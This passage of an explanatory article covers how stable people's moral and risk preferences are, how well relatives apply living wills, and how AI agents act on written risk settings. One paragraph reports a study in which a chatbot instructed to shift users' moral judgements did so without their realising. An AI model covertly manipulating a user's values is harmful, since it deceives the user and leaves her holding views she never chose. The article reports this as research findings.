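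The researchers also trained personal networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the doubly unstable group, errors clearly increased with time for three of the four training sessions, but the increase was modest. For networks trained on the first session, the published regression implies that the error rate rose about 4 percentage points between the first batch of later answers and the last, from roughly 25%. Over this period, the error rate depended much more on which person the network was predicting than on how old its information was.

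### Change or noise

Keswani and colleagues want an AI system to follow some changes in its user's moral preferences and ignore others. They call a change legitimate if it comes from, say, further reflection or more experience with such decisions, and treat changes caused by tiredness, wandering attention or the time of day as noise. The two kinds of change are hard to tell apart because both can produce the same choices.

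Response stability can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from a passing one, because it ignores the order of the answers. Suppose one person chooses Patient A six times and then Patient B four times, while another gives the same ten answers in no particular order. Both have a response stability of 0.6, although the first has probably changed her mind and the second is probably wavering. With enough repetitions, researchers could use the order to tell these cases apart.

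But a lasting change in someone's answers is not necessarily a legitimate one. Participants whose answers were stable tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on and to put more weight on the one they cared about most. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are the ones to follow. Or they may have grown tired of comparing eight features 60 times and taken a shortcut, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues concede that their data fit both explanations and that choices alone cannot show why a person changed.

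In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), fifty-three people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and other scenarios with a neutral chatbot. Their judgements moved in the intended direction only after the persuasive conversations, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants did not realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so the change is hard to call legitimate. An assistant that simply tracked its user's latest views would treat the changed judgements as the user's own considered opinion.

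Other evidence suggests that most short-term changes are noise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and repeated the questions about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% moved from one side of the scale to the other. If they had switched for good reasons, their new judgements should mostly have lasted. But when 241 of the participants answered a third time after another week, the odds of switching were about five times as high for those who had switched before as for those who hadn't. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the scenarios or discussing them had changed their mind, and they accounted for about a fifth of the switches. These self-reports are not very reliable, since some people who reported a change of mind had given the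 same ratings as before, but both results suggest that most of the switches were noise.

Averaging a user's answers reduces noise, because random departures in different sessions tend to cancel out, as in the table above. But if her views change, her old answers no longer represent her, and updating works better. Suppose she has chosen A ten times and then becomes convinced that B is right. An assistant that follows the majority of all her answers will keep choosing A until she has chosen B eleven times. An assistant that follows her latest answer will switch at once, but if she was only wavering, its chance of disagreeing with her next answer is still 2q(1 − q), the same as if it had asked her only once.

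Keswani and colleagues cite training methods that give recent choices more weight and others that tolerate random errors, but none that can identify which kind of change has occurred. For people whose views are still forming, they suggest presenting more cases and aligning the system with the views that emerge. For people who prefer to weigh every case in full, they suggest following current preferences and pointing out inconsistencies. They also recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices. An assistant could do this fairly easily by asking, "Last month you told me to decline invitations without an excuse, and today you asked for one. Is this a new rule or an exception?"

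Averaging also doesn't correct errors that lean one way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the human ratings that developers use to train language models. In one dataset, raters who often contradicted themselves judged prompts 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than more consistent raters did. The scale may explain part of this gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for inconsistency. But if the gap does reflect a bias, averaging more answers would reduce the random error and leave the bias in place.

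Besides change and noise, Ghafouri and colleagues consider a third possibility, that the person had no preference to begin with. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers would discard or downweight answers like these, and improve the question where people are forming a view on the spot. That last description fits the patients whose choice of care depended on which box was already ticked. It may also fit some users choosing moral settings, particularly on questions they have never considered.

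### How far the results apply to an assistant's settings

The kidney studies left little time for anyone's values to change, whereas an assistant might act on a setting for months. Boerstler and colleagues' sessions ran over two weeks, and participants in the larger experiment took on average a little over eight days to complete five sessions and less than four to complete three. The 6% to 20% range is therefore better evidence of how much people waver than of how much their values change, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. Also, a third of the people who passed the attention checks stayed for at least three sessions, and they may well have been more conscientious than the rest.

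The answers in both studies didn't affect any participant or patient. Real consequences might make people more careful or more torn. Kidney allocation is also only one moral question, and an ordinary user's assistant will never face it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found similar rates of instability in other dilemmas, which suggests that it isn't peculiar to kidney allocation, but those dilemmas are just as remote from everyday tasks such as booking a trip.

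There is also little sign that moral choices are unusually unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, repeated the task three days later, and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The formula above gives the same agreement for q = 0.20, the level of the least stable kidney pairs. However, the sample is tiny, and people could also call two replies about equal, which gave them another way to be inconsistent.

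All these experiments test judgements about particular cases, but many presets would be general statements. People's judgements of such statements do not seem much steadier. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found an average correlation of 0.66 between people's first and second ratings of the same dilemma. For a widely used questionnaire of general moral statements, they cite correlations between 0.46 and 0.82.

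People may also describe their own values inaccurately. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them, and compared these reports with the weights in the fitted models. The mismatch was largest among the people with the most stable answers, apparently because they called many features important but decided by only a few, though the difference between groups was only just statistically significant. A user who tells her assistant to weigh honesty, emissions and working conditions may likewise decide almost everything by one of them. An assistant that gave real weight to all three would then follow her instructions but make choices she would not have made.

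## Relatives given a living will: how well people act on written wishes

Even if a patient's wishes have not changed since she wrote them down, someone else has to work out how they apply to her situation. Researchers test how well people do this by putting the same imaginary cases to a patient and her surrogate separately. The patient says what she would want, the surrogate guesses her answer, and the researchers count the matches. In one typical case, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and both say whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

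The usual baseline comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), in which Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Bravo, Arcand and colleagues report in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* (2012) that accuracy in the review was 79% for cases set in the patient's current health but 58% for cases of dementia. Surrogates were therefore less accurate where they are more likely to be needed, since a patient in her current health can usually speak for herself.

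Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that, in these studies, surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than relatives who had the role by law. Surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Doctors were less accurate than surrogates. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that 68% accuracy may be too high an estimate for real decisions, which relatives have to make under stress and in grief.

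### A randomised test of the document

In *Advance directives as acts of communication*, Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested whether having a patient's instructions in writing helps relatives predict what the patient would want. They recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or older, each of whom chose a surrogate. Spouses made up 62% of the surrogates, and the patients' children made up 29%. The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. In the control group, surrogates had no document and predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in each of nine illnesses, for a total of 36 predictions.

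In the other four groups, the patient first filled in a directive and the surrogate read it before making the same predictions. Two groups used a directive based on scenarios and two used one based on the patient's values. For each kind of directive, the pairs in one group also discussed what the patient had written.

None of the four versions made surrogates significantly more accurate, for any illness or any treatment. Surrogates in this trial and others were right about seven times in ten, according to American Medical News' *Defective directives?* (2009). Discussion did make surrogates feel they understood the patient better, at least when the patient had never completed a directive.

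A small benefit could have escaped notice. Each group had about 80 pairs. The trial's abstract doesn't give the spread of scores, but Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, list a study of 249 couples in which the standard deviation of spouses' accuracy was about 16 percentage points. With that spread, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

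16 × √(1/80 + 1/80) ≈ 2.5 points

An improvement would have to reach about 5 points to be statistically significant, and about 7 for the trial to have a good chance of detecting it. Directives may therefore help a little, but the result is not compatible with the large improvement their advocates expected.

Reading the patient's own answers helped surprisingly little. This is probably because the documents often didn't settle the researchers' questions, or because surrogates read them and then answered differently. Angela Fagerlin, one of the trial's researchers, told American Medical News that medicine has too many contingencies to put them all in a living will. Patients may have contradicted their own forms when they answered the questions, but they would have had to do so about three times in ten to account for a match rate of 70%. Later experiments have given AI agents much the same task,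 with a written attitude to risk in place of the directive.

### A 96% match and a kappa of 0.18

A high match rate doesn't prove that the surrogate knows the patient, either. For another study called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department in 2011, along with the relatives or friends who had come with them. The researchers asked the patients, none of whom had come in with a stroke, to imagine having one. In the first scenario, the patients chose between tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and no treatment.

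| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate says yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate says no | 4 | 1 |

The two agreed in 191 + 1 = 192 cases out of 200, or 96%. But 195 patients said yes (97.5%), and so did 195 surrogates. The agreement expected by chance is therefore

0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.951

and

kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Randomly pairing surrogates with strangers would still have produced a match rate of about 95%. Only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug had a surrogate who knew this.

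In the other three scenarios, the alternatives to the drug were a procedure to remove the clot, a place in an ordinary clinical trial, and a place in an adaptive trial, which assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. The last column of the table shows how often a guesser would have been right by predicting, for every patient, the answer that most patients chose.

| Alternative to the drug | Surrogates' match rate | Kappa | Match rate of the most popular answer |
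|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 97.5% |
| Clot removal | 87% | 0.07 | 90.5% |
| Ordinary trial | 74% | 0.11 | 78.5% |
| Adaptive trial | 49% | −0.02 | 58% |

In all four scenarios, the popular answer was right more often than the people who knew the patient. The comparison is a little unfair because a guesser would have to know which answer was popular, though that is easy in the first scenario. Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a crude rule, built from opinion polls, on a set of easier scenarios. The rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%, which is part of the case for software proxies.

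Bryant and colleagues argue that kappa understates agreement here, because it falls towards zero whenever nearly everyone gives the same answer. They prefer AC1, a statistic with the same form as kappa that estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes answers. In the first scenario, that makes chance agreement about 0.05 instead of 0.95, and AC1 is 0.96. Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. A hospital can rely on the 96% to judge how often patients would get the treatment they prefer, but to judge whether relatives can recognise the rare patient who would refuse, it needs to look at the five refusals, which are too few to prove much.

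### Why relatives get it wrong

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) uses a psychological model in which a surrogate can approach the decision in at least four ways. He can predict what the patient would choose, which is substituted judgement. He can instead ask what he would want in her place, decide what would be best for her, or consider his own interests.

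A surrogate who asks what he would want in the patient's place is projecting, and he will often be right by luck. If 80% of people would refuse a certain treatment, a surrogate who knows nothing about the patient and gives his own answer will still match hers 68% of the time. This figure equals the review's average only by coincidence, and relatives surely know something about each other, but the example shows that surrogates can match patients this often without knowing anything about them.

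Batteux and colleagues recruited 12 older couples in England who had been together for 41 years on average. Each person imagined an illness that would be fatal without a burdensome treatment, and gave the lowest chance of success at which they would accept the treatment for themselves and for their partner, in either order. Depending on the scenario, a patient whose treatment failed would die, be permanently bedbound or be unaware of their surroundings. The researchers left one couple with unusual preferences out of the main analysis. People in the other couples accepted treatment for their partners at a chance of success about 9 percentage points lower than they required for themselves. Their decisions for their partners also differed more from the partners' own decisions when the risk was disability than when it was death.

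In interviews, nearly all the participants said they had tried to follow their partner's wishes. When they were unsure of those wishes, they used their own way of deciding or did what seemed best for the partner, and many wanted to give the partner a better chance of living. Earlier experiments that Batteux and colleagues cite suggest that not knowing the other person's wishes is only part of the reason. In those experiments, people avoided a risk of death for someone else more than for themselves, even when they predicted that the other person felt the same way about the risk as they did.

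So a surrogate's attitude to risk can distort a decision even if he understands what the patient wants. Caution can also lead to less treatment. In the ordinary-trial scenario of the stroke study, patients and surrogates disagreed 52 times, and in 34 of those cases the patient would have joined the trial but the surrogate refused.

Relatives also find it easier to say what matters to a person than how much it matters. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over with those of their partners. On 11 wishes for the last months of life, such as not being a burden, respondents gave their partner's exact rating on a four-point scale only 5.1 times on average, but correctly said whether the wish was important or unimportant to their partner 8.6 times. The second figure is partly due to some wishes being easy to guess, since over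 90% of people called them important. But Clayton and colleagues list a study of 267 people with cognitive impairment and their relatives that found a similar pattern. The relatives mostly knew which values were important to the patient, but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24. If the same is true of an assistant, it will learn that its user cares about emissions well before it learns how much extra she would pay for a cleaner flight.

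Most relatives don't realise how often they are wrong. More than 80% of the Swiss respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. *Health surrogates for older adults often don't know their care preferences* (Medical Xpress, 2018) describes an American study of 349 patients and their surrogates, in which 75% of surrogates were extremely confident but only 21% knew what the patient would want in serious illness. The Swiss respondents who felt surer were right more often, but a surrogate who feels sure has little reason to ask what the patient wants.

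### Doctors and ambulance crews

Professionals usually don't know the patient, so projection can't explain why they misread living wills. Their typical mistake is to overlook that a living will normally takes effect only once the patient is terminally ill or permanently unconscious and can no longer communicate. Until then, staff should do everything they would do for anyone else, which American hospitals call "full code". A do-not-resuscitate order, or DNR, by contrast, applies immediately and tells staff not to restart the patient's heart if it stops.

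Ferdinando Mirarchi, an emergency physician in Pennsylvania, has run a series of surveys, called TRIAD, on whether medical staff know the difference between a living will and a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order. In *TRIAD II*, Mirarchi, Kalantzis and colleagues (2009) gave a living will to 127 ambulance staff, and 90% thought it meant the patient was DNR. 92% also understood DNR to mean comfort care or end-of-life care, when it covers only resuscitation. Doctors did little better in TRIAD III, according to American Medical News' *Clearing up confusion on advance directives* (2012). Of 768 doctors at teaching institutions in 34 states, 78% misread living wills as DNR orders. Among the emergency physicians, the figure was 80%.

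KFF Health News describes another of Mirarchi's survey cases, an otherwise healthy woman of 46 whose heart stops after a heart attack. Her living will refuses all potentially lifesaving treatment. Only 43% of more than 700 physicians said they would intervene. This case is less clear-cut than Mirarchi makes it sound, because a doctor who takes such a sweeping refusal literally may not be misunderstanding it. The surveys are also all hypothetical, and some doctors might hesitate less with a real patient. But Mirarchi has described walking into a room where staff stood frozen around a man in cardiac arrest because he had a living will. Mirarchi defibrillated him, and he survived.

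Staff also make the opposite mistake. In online surveys of about 10,000 people, mostly physicians, roughly 20% said they would defibrillate a patient with a clear DNR order. Madeline Neumann, a 92-year-old in Florida, had a living will refusing resuscitation if she was dying. Her nursing home called paramedics, who revived her, and she died a few days later. Her family sued, and a jury found against the home.

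In the ambulance survey, Mirarchi and colleagues also tested a simple fix. They presented similar cases again, with a line added to the living will stating that the patient was full code. The share of staff who would intubate in the first case rose from 15% to 56%. The share who would defibrillate rose from 40% to 59% in the second case and from 36% to 65% in the third. The same people answered both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Even so, between a third and a half would still have withheld treatment from a patient whose living will requested it.

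More specific wording may also help. In *SpezPat*, a randomised pilot study, physicians decided on treatment for lung cancer patients using either a common directive or one written for that disease. In most scenarios, the decisions of physicians with the disease-specific form were closer to what the patients wanted, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

An assistant could overlook a condition in the same way. If the traveller writes "no non-refundable bookings while my mother is in hospital", the assistant might keep paying extra for flexible tickets after her mother has left hospital. A setting that shows whether the rule is active today would serve the same purpose as the "full code" line, if somebody keeps it up to date.

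### How strictly patients want others to follow them

Some patients are willing to have their answers overridden, although the discussion so far has treated any departure from them as an error. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the patient's doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if that was in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39% would allow no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

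For the 39%, a living will is a command, while for the 31% it is closer to advice, so a doctor who treats every living will the same way will fail one of these groups. Sehgal and colleagues recommended asking patients directly how strictly they want others to follow the directive, which takes one extra question.

Fagerlin heard similar things when she interviewed people about their treatment preferences. Many worried about burdening their families, and she concluded that most people don't have very firm views about treatments and "just want the person they love and trust the most" to decide well. This could partly explain why patients are often relaxed about surrogates' poor predictions. It doesn't excuse those predictions, because the experiments asked surrogates to say what the patient would choose. Surrogates who don't know a patient's wishes also gain little from having leeway to override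 them.

A user might likewise want her assistant to treat her budget as a strict limit and her preference for non-stop flights as flexible. The leeway she would give a relative may be a poor guide to how much she should give an assistant, because she presumably gives it out of trust in the relative's judgement and affection.

### Conversation instead of a form

Studies conflict on whether ordinary family conversations help relatives predict a patient's wishes. Among 300 pairs in Clayton and colleagues' review, the odds of a correct prediction were nearly twice as high if the patient had spoken to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. In a study of 2,750 couples, people whose partners had discussed their wishes were less likely to be unsure, but no less likely to be wrong. Neither study assigned the conversations at random, and families who talk in detail probably differ in other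 ways from families who don't.

The 2001 trial did assign patients and their surrogates at random, and Ditto and colleagues took the result as proof that discussion doesn't work. Bravo and colleagues think that conclusion was premature. The discussion was a single brief session in which the patient filled in the form in front of the surrogate and explained her choices. Nobody taught the pair about directives or the conditions involved, and the patient had to record her choices whether or not she had thought about her goals.

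A Spanish-led trial by Barrio-Cantalejo and colleagues, summarised by Bravo and colleagues, used a more demanding conversation. The researchers randomised 171 pairs of patients and surrogates to three groups. The first group had no help, and surrogates in the second worked from the patient's completed directive. In the third, patient and surrogate attended two sessions with a trained nurse, one to learn about end-of-life decisions and one to discuss the patient's preferences in different medical situations. Afterwards, surrogates in the third group were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 50% to 59% in the other two.

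That is a very large difference, but some of it should be discounted for two reasons. The other groups did worse than the 68% baseline, so the conversation group was being compared with a low score. Patients in the conversation group also answered the questionnaire after the sessions, so agreement could have risen because they came round to their relatives' views. A preliminary study described in *Virtual, Nurse-Led Early Primary Palliative Care Intervention (ELICIT) for Community-Dwelling Older Adults* eases the second concern somewhat. Patients and proxies who worked through a directive together in a structured discussion mostly settled their disagreements in favour of what the patient had originally wanted.

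Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, avoided the problem by keeping the patients' first answers fixed. In a Portuguese palliative care service, 58 patients filled in the country's official directive, and their caregivers separately filled it in on the patients' behalf. A physician then spent 40 to 50 minutes with each pair, discussing the patient's directive with half of them and the patient's symptoms with the other half. A month later, the caregivers filled in the form again.

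Agreement rose on eight of the 12 items after the discussions and on three of 12 in the control group. Average agreement across all items went from about 70% to 77% with discussion and from 72% to 69% without. On resuscitation, kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.61 in the discussion group and from 0.16 to 0.19 in the control group. None of the changes in agreement on single items was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 29 pairs in each group. The trial is weak evidence, but its results are in the same direction as the Spanish trial's and suggest a more believable effect size.

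Who takes part in the discussion also seems to matter. In a trial with 184 American veterans, patients received a 52-page workbook and half an hour with a social worker, and researchers prompted their healthcare providers to discuss the plans with them. The providers became better at predicting the patients' treatment preferences, but the relatives, who weren't included in the discussion, did not. A smaller trial included relatives in one or two sessions with a facilitator and found a moderate improvement that was not statistically significant. In a third trial, with 60 older women and their proxies, hearing the woman discuss her values made a significant difference on only three of 30 decisions, and one or two of those could easily be chance.

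The successful conversations gave patients a chance to correct mistakes, which a form doesn't provide. A relative who reads "no heroic measures" can think it includes antibiotics and never learn otherwise. If a nurse asks him in front of the patient what he would do about pneumonia, the patient can tell him he is wrong. Going through several cases also reveals conditions and exceptions that the patient didn't think to write down. When the traveller chooses "somewhat cautious", an assistant could similarly show her which of two or three flights it would book and let her object.

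## AI agents given a written risk preference

An assistant that books flights for someone who ticked "somewhat cautious" needs a rule for comparing uncertain outcomes, and those two words don't contain one. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed such a rule, called risk-weighted expected utility. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use it to describe how a cautious AI agent could weigh its options. For a bet with two possible outcomes, the rule is

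value = u(worst) + r(p) × [u(best) − u(worst)]

In this formula, u(x) is how much the user values outcome x, p is the chance of the better outcome, and r is a function that adjusts that chance to her attitude. She is sure to get at least the worst outcome, and the second term adds something for the chance of doing better. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary average. A cautious user counts the better outcome for less than its probability, which r(p) = p^k captures when k is above 1. (One sentence in the appendix by Clatterbuck and colleagues has this the wrong way round, but their worked example is correct.)

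Suppose she can have 3 units for certain, or flip a coin that wins her 10 or loses her 1. The flip is worth −1 + 0.5^k × 11 to her. At k = 1 that comes to 4.5, so she flips. The two options tie when 0.5^k = 4/11, which means

k = log(11/4) / log 2 ≈ 1.46

and above that she takes the sure 3. The table applies the same settings to the London trip, where the connecting flight costs $500 with a one-in-ten chance of another $900, and the direct flight costs $620.

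| k | Value of the coin flip | Choice against a sure 3 | Risk-weighted cost of the connecting flight | Choice against the direct flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.50 | Flip | $590 | Connecting |
| 1.2 | 3.79 | Flip | $607 | Connecting |
| 1.4 | 3.17 | Flip | $623 | Direct |
| 1.5 | 2.89 | Sure 3 | $632 | Direct |
| 2.0 | 1.75 | Sure 3 | $671 | Direct |

Raising the setting from 1.4 to 1.5 reverses the decision about the coin flip, but an error that small loses the user little. A user at 1.4 values the flip at 3.17, so an assistant that takes the sure 3 loses her only 0.17. If she means 1.2 and the assistant assumes 2, it loses her 0.79 by her own valuation. The table also shows that someone at 1.4 pays extra for the direct flight but accepts the coin flip, so the same attitude can look cautious in one decision and bold in another.

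A single number, k, may not describe a user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, though both lose money on average. If a person values money in proportion to its amount, buying insurance requires k above 1 and buying a lottery ticket requires k below 1. More elaborate formulas exist, but Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that any of them fits a person across situations, and they advise developers against treating one as the truth about a user.

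### Proxy or tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two models for deciding whose attitude to risk an agent should have. A proxy copies the user's attitude as far as it can learn it. A tool's maker fixes or narrows its attitude, though the user may be able to pick from a menu.

The proxy model suits an agent that writes emails and arranges meetings in a user's name, because the agent represents her badly if it takes chances she never would. The model also looks better if people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a risky bet and wins. The adviser has still harmed her if she minds other people gambling with her savings, but not if she was cautious only to make sure she had enough money.

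But an assistant that copies a user's caution one decision at a time can work against her aims. Many people would refuse a coin flip that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails, yet would accept a hundred such flips. A hundred flips gain $12,500 on average and lose money overall only about 7% of the time. An assistant makes many small decisions, so if it copied her refusal each time, it would turn down a set of risks she might well want to take together.

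A user's caution can also endanger other people. If she dreads being late, a self-driving car that acts only on that preference might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

Developers have reasons to keep some control. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers, who owe users a duty of care, should test agents with different attitudes to risk before release and publish their track records, such as the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. This is easier for a few fixed profiles than for millions of individually tuned proxies. Pension menus already work this way. In a hypothetical comparison by the broker Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year from 1970 to 2014 with a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive one returned 10.0% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Figures like these, unlike a label such as "cautious", let a saver choose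 a portfolio without knowing her risk parameter, k.

The developer also has to pick a default, and many users will presumably keep it, as many patients kept the pre-ticked box on their directives. Buchak advises assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude when the person's own is unknown. In her example, a carpool driver who finds the back seatbelts broken may fix them without asking his passengers, even if this makes them late, but he must ask before driving them unbelted. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but ignores the harm of depriving them of gains, which hardly matters for seatbelts but does for a savings account.

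A risk setting could also be used to shift blame to the user. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car had alerted its human supervisor only 0.2 seconds before impact, yet prosecutors indicted only the supervisor. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that approval means little unless the person has the time and information to give it properly. The same should apply when a user ticked a box marked "aggressive" months earlier without seeing what it would lead to.

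On balance they favour the tool model, partly because they distrust the questionnaires a proxy would depend on. People facing imaginary lotteries underestimate how cautious they would be with large sums of real money, and different questionnaires rank the same people in different orders. Asking people to rate their general willingness to take risks works better. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, these ratings predicted behaviour in experiments with real money.

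Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into five classes by their answer on a scale from 0 to 10, with one agent for each class. For an international flight, the agent for people who answer 0 or 1 would get them to the airport six hours early, the middle agent three hours, and the agent for those who answer 9 or 10 one hour. Each agent could then adjust to its user within a single domain, such as travel. OpenAI funded this work, and the work's conclusion leaves developers with more control, but the argument about questionnaires is based on independent research.

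A developer can also combine the two models by letting the agent copy the user's attitude to risk within set limits. The limits keep the agent from copying a reckless driver without imposing one level of caution on everyone else. This seems the better design for ordinary purchases, provided the agent can find out the user's attitude.

### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested two ways of telling an agent about its user's attitude to risk. Subjects either described their attitude in words, which is a preset based on stated preferences, or let the agent see their past choices, which are revealed preferences. The researchers recruited American adults online and analysed data from 267, after excluding six whose prompts were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

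Subjects first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with the average payment, the variability and other statistics on screen. They then wrote free-form instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. They had at least a minute to write them and could look back at their choices. Finally, each subject decided whether the agent should receive their choices or their instructions.

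In the second part, she chose for herself in 13 new pairs. She didn't know that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents' predictions, so she had no reason to follow her own instructions just to make the two match. The researchers randomly drew one decision to count for real money, either from her own choices or from those an agent had made for her, so she had a reason to write her instructions carefully.

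The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model when the experiment began. The table shows their match rates on the second 13 choices.

| What the agent knew about the person | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The 65% in the first row is a baseline, like the popular answer in the stroke study, because an agent can score that much without knowing anything about the person. A prompt added 6 points to it and the choices added 9. The questions differ too much to compare these scores meaningfully with the 68% that relatives achieve for patients, even though the figures are close.

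Two of the 13 pairs in each part were easy, with one lottery plainly better than the other, and both agents predicted nearly all of these correctly. On the five hard pairs, the match rate was 69% for the agent given choices and 66% for the agent given a written prompt. On average, two choices from the harder pairs were enough to do as well as a written prompt. Two easy choices weren't enough, presumably because nearly everyone answers those pairs the same way.

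The other six pairs in each part tested for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. In one version, a person chooses between a sum M for certain and an 80% chance of a larger sum H. Elsewhere in the list, she chooses between a 25% chance of M and a 20% chance of H. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, yet many people choose the certain M in the first pair and the 20% chance of H in the second.

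No setting of k can reproduce that pattern. If a payment of zero has zero utility, the formula compares u(M) with 0.8^k × u(H) in the first pair, and 0.25^k × u(M) with 0.2^k × u(H) in the second. Dividing both sides of the second comparison by 0.25^k gives the first, so the formula ranks M and H the same way in both pairs.

Three-quarters of the subjects showed at least one reversal of this general kind. Each additional reversal, up to the maximum of four, was associated with a match rate about 4 points lower for the agent given the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the agent given the choices. Among people with no reversals, the two agents did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have preferences with more dimensions, which are harder to put into words. This fits the results, but other explanations are possible.

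The agent given a subject's choices was more accurate than the agent given a written prompt for 46% of subjects and less accurate for 28%, with ties for the rest. Subjects could not reliably tell which agent was better for them. Excluding ties, 56% handed the decision to their better agent, which is not distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistake was in what they expected. Those who chose the agent with the prompt believed on average that it was the more accurate of the two, when it was the less accurate. Users would therefore struggle to pick the better option on a settings page that offered "describe your preferences" and "learn from my choices".

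### The wording and the reading

A poor match can mean that people described themselves badly or that the model misread a good description. The best evidence on this comes from prompts written by Claude, which had the same 13 choices and instructions as the subjects. An agent that read Claude's descriptions scored 73%, close enough to 74% that the difference could be chance. So a written description can contain nearly everything useful in the choices, and the model can act on it. The human prompts were much shorter, averaging 239 characters compared with 1,546, and used words such as "highest" and "chance" more often, while Claude's used "expected" and "value" more often.

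Claude also seems to have made good use of the choices. Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic model of risk aversion to the same 13 choices. It predicted 75% of the later choices, and the difference from Claude's accuracy was within the margin of error.

AI-written prompts are not always better, however. The researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar results overall, but GPT's own prompts scored 71%, the same as those written by humans. GPT scored 74% when it used Claude's prompts. This again suggests that how a prompt was worded mattered more than how the model read it.

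Other experiments show that models usually get the direction of a stated risk attitude right, and that their errors are mostly in its degree and scope. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), prompts that called for caution made open models such as Llama 3.1 less risk-seeking. Matching the degree is harder. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) asked a small Google model, Gemma 2, to choose between a stock-market fund and US Treasury bonds while telling it to be 10%, 20%, 30% and so on more risk-averse. Its preference for the bonds changed in jumps. The jumps persisted in GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, even with finer steps, so a slider that only inserts a percentage into the prompt may have no effect for several notches before causing a large change.

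Chen and colleagues also had Gemma choose between two projects with exactly the same risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million, so caution should not have affected its choice. As the instruction to be risk-averse grew stronger, the model eventually picked the $7 million project. To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The instruction had increased activity linked to risk aversion, but had also reduced activity linked to budgeting for investments. When the researchers increased the risk-aversion activity directly, the model's choices between the fund and the bonds shifted smoothly, and it kept picking the better project. Developers could perhaps build a risk setting this way, but a user who only types instructions cannot adjust the model's internal activity directly.

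Auctions give a similar result. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, however cautious you are. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes an experiment in which models told to be risk-averse underbid by 4.71 on average, compared with 2.67 without that instruction. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, overbid by 8.40 when told to seek risk. A user who tells an assistant to be careful with her money could lose an auction she would have won by bidding what the item was worth to her.

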